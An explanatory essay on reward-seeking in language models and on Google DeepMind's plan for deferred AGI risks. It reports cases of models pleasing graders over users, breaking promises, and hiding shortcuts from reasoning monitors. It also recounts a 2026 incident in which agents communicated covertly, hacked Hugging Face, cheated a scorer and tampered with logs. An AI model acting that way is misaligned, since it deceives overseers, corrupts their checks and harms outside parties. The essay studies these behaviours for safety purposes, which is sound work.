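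A reward-seeker has learned the more general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, it behaves the same as a model whose goal is the task itself. The two behave differently when nobody is grading. They also differ when the grader makes mistakes, because the reward-seeker will then do what looks correct to the grader, even if it is wrong. In the extreme case, a reward-seeker might try to take control of the grading.

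Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole. In 2024, Anthropic compared reward hacking to scientists publishing many poor papers to advance their careers. A model can learn such a trick as a habit, such as skipping difficult software tests, without considering what the grader wants. A reward-seeker, by contrast, may behave impeccably if it thinks the grader wants good behaviour.

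### When the leading models predicted text

Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, describes 2019 to 2023 as a period when researchers made language models larger and trained them on more internet text, but kept the same objective of predicting the next word or fragment of a word. A model trained only this way has little to gain from influencing a grader, because the text it has to predict already exists and the model cannot change it.

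Older writing on AI safety had not prepared people for language models. In 2023, Scott Alexander recalled on the blog Astral Codex Ten that researchers had spent the 2010s comparing three designs: an agent that pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie that carries out one order at a time, and an oracle that only answers questions. Language models did not seem to be any of these.

Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Janus, proposed a fourth category, the simulator. It compared a language model to the laws of physics, which govern people with goals as well as rocks. Similarly, a model can continue a ruthless schemer's speech or a weather report without sharing the schemer's aims. Janus wrote that models like GPT "do not seem globally agentic", though a suitable prompt can make them behave as if they had a goal.

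This could reassure someone worried about reward-seeking, but Janus did not say that people should stop working on it. Janus complained that researchers had thought a great deal about where RL might lead but had given "surprisingly little conceptual attention" to where prediction might lead. Janus also said only that prediction "may create AGI or its foundation", which leaves room for developers to build something else on top.

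Few people explicitly lowered the priority of reward-seeking in these years. Mostly, people began to picture a different kind of system, though some prominent researchers did not. Ajeya Cotra, for instance, assumed in her 2022 argument about AI takeover that developers would add training on human feedback.

Developers were also still using RL. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT in March 2022. OpenAI trained a language model on examples written by people, trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and then used RL to train the first model to produce answers that the second rated highly. The leading chatbots were trained with a grader from the beginning, although most of their training was still prediction.

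### Would reinforcement learning produce reward-seekers anyway?

Alex Turner gave another reason to doubt the danger in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that RL, at least of the usual kind, would not produce systems that mainly care about reward. His argument is about what would happen if developers did build AI with heavy RL, so it doesn't depend on the earlier claim that they wouldn't.

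His argument starts from how the training works. In the simplest version of policy-gradient RL, the method he had in mind, each attempt changes the model's internal settings by

step size × (score − average score) × the direction that makes the actions just taken more likely.

The score determines how far and in which direction the settings move. The model does not receive it as something to enjoy or collect. Turner describes reward as chiselling ways of thinking into the model. If a model solves a maze because it has learned to look for an exit, a high score strengthens its tendency to look for exits. It would strengthen a desire for high scores only if such a desire had already helped produce the successful attempt.

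Turner defined a "reward optimizer" strictly, as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. By this definition, a high score is not evidence of reward-seeking, because a model that aims only to complete the task could earn the same score.

The argument depends on the training method. An AI that predicts the score of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction is pursuing the score by design. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. In a note added in September 2023, Turner says his essay concerns policy-gradient methods that do not plan in this way.

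Turner has since argued that cheating by language models does not refute him either, because a model that copies the expected answers into its code has found an unintended solution and need not want reward for its own sake. The distinction is fair, but a model could still do a lot of damage in pursuit of a high score without valuing the score for its own sake.

### Reinforcement learning returns

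In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the reasoning model o1. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a graph from the announcement, which shows o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rising as OpenAI used more computing power to train it. Lambert dates "the RL era" from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. In this kind of RL, a program often grades the model's attempts by checking whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, so developers can score millions of attempts without paying anyone to read them.

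According to Lambert, by December 2026 RL was on balance using more computing power than the prediction stage, and leading developers were training models in about a million environments, each with its own tasks and grader. One model, Beam, trained to predict text for just under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then trained with RL for four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type, so RL took at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

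Signs of reward-seeking came with it. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, while stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader, and answered 4. This is almost exactly the choice in Turner's definition, but Højmark and colleagues picked the example for its clarity, so it does not show how common such choices are. They also cite a report from Anthropic on a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

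Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as training on the questions in a test or playing down problems with their work. It calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent" but argues that it increasingly resembles a general motive to do well in training and tests.

### Telling a reward-seeker from an obedient model

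Neither anecdotes nor ordinary tests can settle whether RL is making models more reward-seeking. In ordinary tests, a reward-seeker and an obedient model behave alike whenever their graders and developers want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided this problem by changing what a model believed about its grader.

They began with a harmless question of programming style. Python programmers can build a list in a single compact expression or with a longer loop, and neither is wrong. The researchers generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, and made two copies of a model. They trained one copy on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards the compact style and users prefer loops, and the other on documents that reverse these preferences. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks:

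grader gap = share of compact code from the first copy − share from the second.

An obedient model should write more compact code when users prefer it, which gives a negative gap. A reward-seeker should follow the grader's preference instead, which gives a positive gap. Telling the model only what the grader preferred would not have worked, because the model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing.

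To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three other sets of tasks it had trouble with the model trained to please users. The researchers also tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other, which Redwood had independently judged to be the weaker cheat.

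The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. It tested three questions of style and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in pairs, which required 36 retrained copies of each version. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average, whichever party it was up against. Results for conflicts between two of the other parties changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, since that should have affected every pair.

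The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its task. Before the test, one copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
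|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Its behavior changed more when it learned that the grader valued honesty. It then kept its promise nine times out of ten, even though the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only that result would think the model was honest.

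This is strong evidence about one training run, but it is uncertain how far the result generalises. The tasks were mostly short, and the increase was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main sets. Safety training might also have changed the outcome. In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

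Experiments on reward hacking have also had mixed results. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four games with deliberate loopholes and found that the models often learned to exploit them. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI had more trouble than expected getting models to cheat through RL. It suspected that the Qwen 3 models it had used carry the habit from one programming problem to another less readily than OpenAI's open models do. RL can make a model more reward-seeking, but it doesn't always, and nobody can yet predict when it will.

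Turner's argument is weaker than it was, but it has not been refuted. Turner denied only that training would make reward a model's main and ultimate goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whatever its reason for pleasing the grader. The late version of o3 might value approval for its own sake, or it might have learned that pleasing graders is a good way to finish tasks. Either would be a problem for a developer who needs the model to keep its promises.

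### Why varied training might make it worse

An obvious way to fix the AI that ran right instead of looking for the coin is to move the coin in some of the training levels. More varied training removes many false lessons of this kind, but it may not remove reward-seeking, because pleasing the grader earns a high score wherever the coin is.

More varied training could even encourage reward-seeking. Suppose a developer runs a million practice attempts, split evenly among 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can then be practiced 100,000 times. With 100,000 environments, it can be practiced only 10 times. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in all million attempts either way, so it gains an advantage over such tricks as training becomes more varied.

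*Physics of RL* turned this idea into a simple mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning wins if there is enough variety, even if it is rare when training begins. The boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability of such reasoning multiplies the variety needed for it to win by about the same factor each time.

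Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. The researchers tested the framework on several training set-ups, but nobody has shown that variety has this effect in a leading company's full training run. If the prediction is right, developers who add environments to make their models more capable are also making reward-seeking more likely.

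### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but a developer who reads it to look for reward-seeking will not catch all of it. In tests designed to elicit this behavior from the early and late versions of o3, Højmark and colleagues found that the models discussed the grader in 30–32% of cases but took an action aimed at it in 39–42%.

Training can widen this gap. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a model penalised for revealing an intent to cheat in its reasoning could go on cheating and hide the intent. They advised developers against putting strong pressure on written reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar case. During training, Google accidentally applied a penalty for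 taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, which taught the model to keep quiet about some of them. The shortcuts that it openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Companies that follow the same rule can still see many of the shortcuts their models take, but they have to tolerate reasoning that describes behaviour they dislike. Penalising the reasoning of a reward-seeker is a particularly bad idea, because the model can learn more about what graders want from the penalty.

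### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. These were the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they spent a total of six days at the company.

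OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Redwood Research, about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Although only a small fraction of the agents joined in, they kept the operation going for days.

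Their efforts to deceive the scoring program are the most relevant part. Greenblatt says that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that would work on any of the test's problems. They then worked together for several days to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. An agent that only wanted to do the task its developers had set would have had no reason to do most of this.

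The incident still does not prove that the agents wanted a high score for its own sake. OpenAI found that during training its models had become steadily more likely to probe their surroundings for weaknesses, and that a model that succeeded at a task after using an earlier message board became more likely to use a new one. The agents might have been repeating habits that had worked before. Turner's account of training would predict such habits, which were dangerous whatever the agents wanted.

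OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The prototype is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI's products behave, but a company's unreleased models can evidently do harm outside the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The outside researchers had over a thousand complete transcripts, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7–13, so their findings are less informative about how the behaviour developed during training.

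### Two training methods in one model

In 2022, it was fairly accurate to describe the leading models as predictors of text. As a forecast, the description held for about two years, until o1. The forecasting error was modest, because developers kept prediction and greatly expanded a second stage of training that InstructGPT already had. Google DeepMind's safety plans assume that developers will go on building AI in the current way. Even that assumption might not have alerted anyone to this change, since developers were still using the same training methods in different proportions.

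The more serious mistake was to treat prediction and RL as alternatives, so that more of one meant less danger from the other. Reward-seeking requires training that scores a model's behaviour and a model that can work out what the scorer rewards. An AI that learns a video game only from rewards meets the first condition but doesn't know what a grader is, whereas a language model has read about exams, software tests and AI training before it receives its first reward. The rise of chatbots weakened the first condition for a few years but made the second much easier to meet. Cotra's 2022 argument had already combined the two kinds of training, so people could have seen the possibility at the time.

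It is hard to say how much harm this mistake did, because so few people put it in writing. In 2024, before o1 appeared, Anthropic was still publishing research on models that tamper with their own rewards. Some useful work also had to wait for models that could learn from documents, which a game-playing AI cannot do. Højmark and colleagues relied on this ability to change a model's beliefs about its grader.

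Delay became harder to excuse after September 2024, when OpenAI announced that more RL was making its models better. People who had stopped worrying because chatbots mostly predicted text now had a public reason to start again. Højmark and colleagues published their measurements 22 months later, in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

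## Google DeepMind's published list of deferred risks

Few of the people who stopped worrying about reward-seeking wrote down their reasons or what would change their minds. Google DeepMind's researchers were more explicit. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues published a 145-page plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, in which they listed the risks they chose not to work on and the assumptions about AI development behind the plan.

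Google DeepMind uses "severe harm" to mean an incident serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and leaves the exact threshold to society. Human extinction is far above the threshold, and a fatal self-driving car crash is below it because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. The company is considering AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

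### The evidence dilemma

For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend "observe and mitigate", in which developers release a technology in stages, watch for problems and fix them. Rules that come too early can be costly without protecting anyone. They cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

Nobody can safely use this method for a disaster that might end civilisation. Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule it out by calculation before they tested a bomb. The evidence dilemma is that people who instead take precautions with little evidence may prepare for the wrong thing or do more harm than good.

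Shah and his co-authors try to avoid it by asking whether anyone can foresee how AI would gain the abilities that a danger requires. If so, they work on the danger now, even if it does not yet look likely. If not, they defer that work until there is more evidence. The evidence might show that the worry was unfounded, or what kind of defence would work. They cover cyberattacks by AI because a model had already found at least one new vulnerability in real software. They defer the danger of AI editing its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

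In the expected-value formula, this rule mostly concerns leverage, because someone who does not know how a dangerous ability will arise may be able to do much more about it later.

### What the assumptions allow

Shah and colleagues base the plan on five main assumptions about AI development.

| Assumption | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers keep using current methods | Safety measures can be designed for today's kind of AI |
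| AI can surpass the most capable humans | Human supervisors need help from AI |
| Powerful AI is plausible by 2030 | Measures that developers can adopt quickly come first |
| AI may greatly speed up AI research | Safety research has to use AI too |
| Capability grows roughly in step with inputs | Researchers can test the plan as AI improves and defer distant risks |

They defend the first assumption only for about the next five years, and consider two ways it could fail. If progress stalls, much of their work will become less relevant, but so will the dangers it addresses. If a new approach to AI replaces the current one, many of their plans will no longer suit it, even though the danger remains.

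The second assumption makes supervision difficult, since people cannot reliably judge work they do not understand. One proposed solution is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers while a human judges the exchange. Shah and his co-authors think methods like this could work for AI moderately more capable than its supervisors, though perhaps not for superintelligence.

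Because powerful AI might arrive by 2030, the plan also leaves out theoretical research that could take many years to become useful. Google DeepMind still thinks such research deserves funding. In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that everyone giving up on long-term work would be a major mistake. He doubts that universities will do enough of it and thinks Google would be a great place for it.

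To assess acceleration, Shah and colleagues use r from the model of self-improvement described earlier. If r is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last. They cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value above 1 is quite possible. In four other areas, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. They conclude that runaway acceleration is plausible enough to plan for.

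The last assumption, which Google DeepMind calls approximate continuity, sets no limit on progress per year, so AI could pass through several generations in a few months without violating it. Researchers would still encounter weaker systems before stronger ones, but might have only weeks to study each.

The plan therefore also requires safety research to speed up. Shah and his co-authors expect AI to help safety and capability research about equally in the near term, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and preparing data. Later, AI might help capability research more. They say developers may then need to invest more in applying AI to safety, but they leave the question of how to do so to future work, even though deferring the other risks safely depends partly on the answer.

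Google DeepMind's protections against misuse also depend on the assumption that dangerous abilities will appear in leading models from centralised developers, who can restrict access to them. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a company's restrictions delay an attacker only until someone releases an equally capable model without them.

### Why each risk is missing from the plan

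The plan leaves out several risks, and only some of the reasons depend on how AI develops.

| Risk left out | Main reason | Does the reason depend on a scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | Models learn too little while running | Yes |
| AI that edits its own weights | For now, AI will do research much as humans do | Yes |
| New risks from superintelligence | Nobody knows what abilities it would have | Yes |
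| Mistakes | Ordinary safety engineering should prevent severe harm | Only in part |
| Structural risks | Solutions often need new norms or institutions | No |

Goal drift means that a model's goals change while it is in use. A model might reason its way to a new understanding of the world in which its old goals no longer have a clear meaning, and its safety training might then no longer apply. This differs from the AI that ran right instead of looking for a coin, which had the wrong goal from the start, an error that Shah and colleagues do try to prevent.

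Google DeepMind's researchers deferred goal drift because models in 2025 seemed poor at learning new skills while running. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, and a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra that AI would lag behind humans at this kind of learning for a long time. They also thought that the design of current models limits the amount of step-by-step reasoning these models can do. They said developers should keep measuring this kind of learning so they notice if goal drift becomes more plausible. Mowshowitz suspected that the researchers were already wrong to consider goal drift distant.

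Self-improvement is mostly within the plan's scope, because Shah and colleagues expect AI to do research much as people do. If a misaligned model sabotages that research, the same monitoring and access controls apply as for any other AI agent.

For superintelligence, Google DeepMind relies on "bootstrapping", in which each generation of aligned AI helps to align the next. It expects automated researchers to have made human ones obsolete by the time superintelligence is possible. But bootstrapping requires AI that is trying to help. Monitoring might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but sabotage in novel safety research would be harder to detect, and the model might simply not do its best work. Researchers can therefore leave superintelligence until later only if they succeed in aligning earlier systems. Mowshowitz recalls that people on LessWrong used to consider alignment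 research the last job they would want to give an AI, because it demands so much trust and understanding. He still thinks so, but sees few practical alternatives.

Shah and colleagues define a mistake as harm that the AI did not know it would cause. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because nobody had told it that the line needed maintenance. They think that testing, gradual deployment and automatic checks on an AI's actions can make severe accidents very unlikely, with two possible exceptions. An AI doing scientific research might unknowingly create something catastrophic, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Armies might also deploy AI too early because they fear falling behind, so this exception depends on how competitive the world is.

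Structural risks, such as the gradual loss of human influence, are missing for a different reason. Each may need its own solution, often involving laws or institutions that an AI company cannot create. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to divide up work, but it doesn't indicate how likely or urgent they are. Shah and his co-authors describe these risks as slow enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them, but that time is useful only if somebody else takes up the work.

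Mowshowitz adds a case that fits none of the categories well. A person might let an AI make more and more of their decisions until they have lost control of their own life, even though nobody misused the AI and it did everything the person asked. This would probably count as a structural risk under the plan, but the plan's definition of structural risk involves many people, organisations or AI systems, and this could happen to one person using one assistant.

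### The dispute over continuity

The assumption of approximate continuity does the most to justify deferral. *Continuity Assumptions*, an earlier essay, argues that if progress is continuous, AI will not go from being very bad at deception to killing everyone in a single training step. Earlier systems would try to deceive people and do it badly, and researchers could study these systems and show them to sceptics.

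Samuel Albanie, who helped write Google DeepMind's plan, discussed continuity on AXRP (2025). In the plan, Shah and colleagues defend it at length, starting from Grace's finding that large jumps are uncommon in the history of technology. They add that when thousands of researchers are improving something, the researchers divide the work into many smaller problems. A breakthrough on one often has a limited effect because the others still hold back progress.

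They also cite evidence from AI. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power it took to train the model. But Owen (2024) found errors of up to 20 points when extrapolating scores on broad tests to models trained with ten times as much computing power.

Performance on a single task is harder to predict than average performance across many tasks. Shah and his co-authors looked for cases where a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step of scaling. They found only a few, including GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen to trip up language models. Training each of these models took roughly ten times as much computing power as training its predecessor, and steps that large are rare.

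Some apparent jumps come from how people score a test. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its chance of getting each step right rises from 70% to 95%, its success rate rises from about 3% to 60%. The underlying improvement may be smooth, but a hacker also needs every step of an attack to work. Shah and colleagues accept this point and say that a smoother score does not necessarily support their assumption.

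They also acknowledge that people can find better ways to use a model after its release. Glazunov and Brand (2024) improved performance on one hacking benchmark by up to 20 times with methods such as giving a model tools and letting it reason in steps. If outsiders discover such a method, everyone with access to the model could suddenly gain abilities that the developer never tested for safety.

Mowshowitz accepts that a developer should plan mainly for continuous progress but does not consider it a safe assumption. He says GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like fairly abrupt advances to people outside the companies, and he expects more once AI is improving AI. He also complains that it is unclear how large or frequent jumps would have to be to break the assumption. Shah and colleagues partly answer this by treating a jump as too large if it takes a model from complete inability to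 reliable success, and too general if it affects many abilities at once. On frequency, they say only that jumps must be rare enough to handle with reasonable resources.

The assumption has held up fairly well since then. Even Claude Mythos Preview, the release that most resembled a jump up to late 2026, was less than a year ahead of the previous trend. But this record does not address another objection, shared by Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky, that behaviour can change abruptly when a gradually improving model becomes able to use a new strategy. The attack on Hugging Face, which followed a steady change in the models' habits during training, was a small example.

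Rohin Shah, the plan's lead author, made a similar point in an interview Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025. Speaking for himself, not Google, Shah expected people to see many problems in advance and make progress on them. But safety methods have to keep working once AI is strong enough to take over, even on an AI that has been waiting for that point. Shah also did not think the good behaviour of current models was much evidence of how future ones would behave, because current models could not yet do the things that worried him.

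### Problems that later AI cannot solve

Some people would solve alignment first and leave nearly every other problem to aligned AI, not only gradual disempowerment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that leaving problems to aligned AI is right in some cases and wrong in many others.

They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human decisions speed up much less. To show what this would mean, they imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the American side would have taken a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

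MacAskill and Moorhouse give three main reasons for starting work on a problem before superintelligence arrives:

- The problem may come first. A leader could use moderately advanced AI to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence that might have restored the balance of power.
- An opportunity to solve it may close. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and early rules can last for decades.
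- Early work may bring useful AI advice sooner or to more people. Civil servants in sensitive jobs, for example, could not easily use the best public models in 2025, and changing procurement and security rules takes time.

Some opportunities close because people learn who is winning. The United States and China might agree now that whichever of them wins the race to superintelligence will share power with the other, since a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is better for most purposes than a 20% chance of all of them. A country that has already won has little reason to make such an agreement.

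Other work can wait. If AI will soon be much better at discovering drugs, extra money for searches by human researchers helps only until that AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, though they want a few people to develop expertise in it.

By these tests, new risks from superintelligence are a fairly good choice to defer, because nobody knows what they will be and AI may be able to help by the time they appear. Goal drift is a worse choice, because it could affect the AI systems that are supposed to do the later safety research. Structural risks are the worst choice, because institutions change slowly and people may lose the power to change them as AI replaces workers and officials. An AI company may be right to leave work on structural risks to others, but society cannot safely defer it.

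### Whether there will be enough time

A sound deferral needs a stated premise, a sign that would show the premise failing, and enough time to respond once the sign appears. The time requirement is the hardest to meet if progress accelerates. In a simple model, people have enough time if

W / s ≥ D + R / a.

W is the time between the sign and the danger at today's rate of progress, and s is how many times faster AI progress becomes. D is the time people need to notice the sign and decide what to do. R is how long the safety research would take at today's pace, and a is how many times faster that research becomes.

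For example, suppose that the sign appears 24 months ahead, people need 3 months to decide, and the research takes 12 months.

| AI progress | Safety research | Warning | Time needed | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed | Ordinary speed | 24 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 4× as fast | 4× as fast | 6 months | 6 months | none |
| 4× as fast | 2× as fast | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months too late |
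| 8× as fast | 8× as fast | 3 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months too late |

Shah and colleagues expect deferral to work as long as safety research accelerates along with AI. In this model, faster research is not enough because people still need three months to decide. If the response instead requires a treaty that takes two years to negotiate, people would be too late even without any acceleration.

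Google DeepMind's approach to misuse comes closest to meeting all three requirements. The company sets capability thresholds and tests its models against them. Shah and colleagues describe the common practice of adding a safety buffer, so that a model triggers a warning before it reaches the threshold. Some developers measure the buffer in months and others in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that effective compute for training was growing more than tenfold a year. A fourfold buffer lasts about seven months at tenfold annual growth, and would last less than four months if growth rose to a hundredfold.

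Google DeepMind gives a premise for deferring work on goal drift and a sign that the work should start, but does not specify how well a model would have to learn while running to count as that sign, or how long the work would take. For superintelligence, it names no specific sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a "trigger point" for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Even that might come too late for work that takes a long time, given how quickly Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew during 2026.

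Mowshowitz thinks companies should make firm commitments in advance about who can raise the alarm after a sudden jump and what happens next, because there will be little time and strong pressure to carry on.

Shah is sceptical of such commitments. He told 80,000 Hours that safety researchers used to favour training models on extra writing about alignment, so that the models could help with alignment research. Many now prefer to remove such writing from the training data, partly because a misaligned model could learn from it how to evade its developers' safeguards. A company that had promised to include it would have committed itself to a mistake. Shah also thinks companies can drop their promises, and notes that Anthropic weakened the wording of some of its own.

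He would prefer outside evaluators with good access to a company and time to study its work in detail. They could check whether the premise behind a deferral still holds, without the company having to promise a particular response years in advance. But an evaluator cannot make the company act, so this solves only part of the problem Mowshowitz raises.
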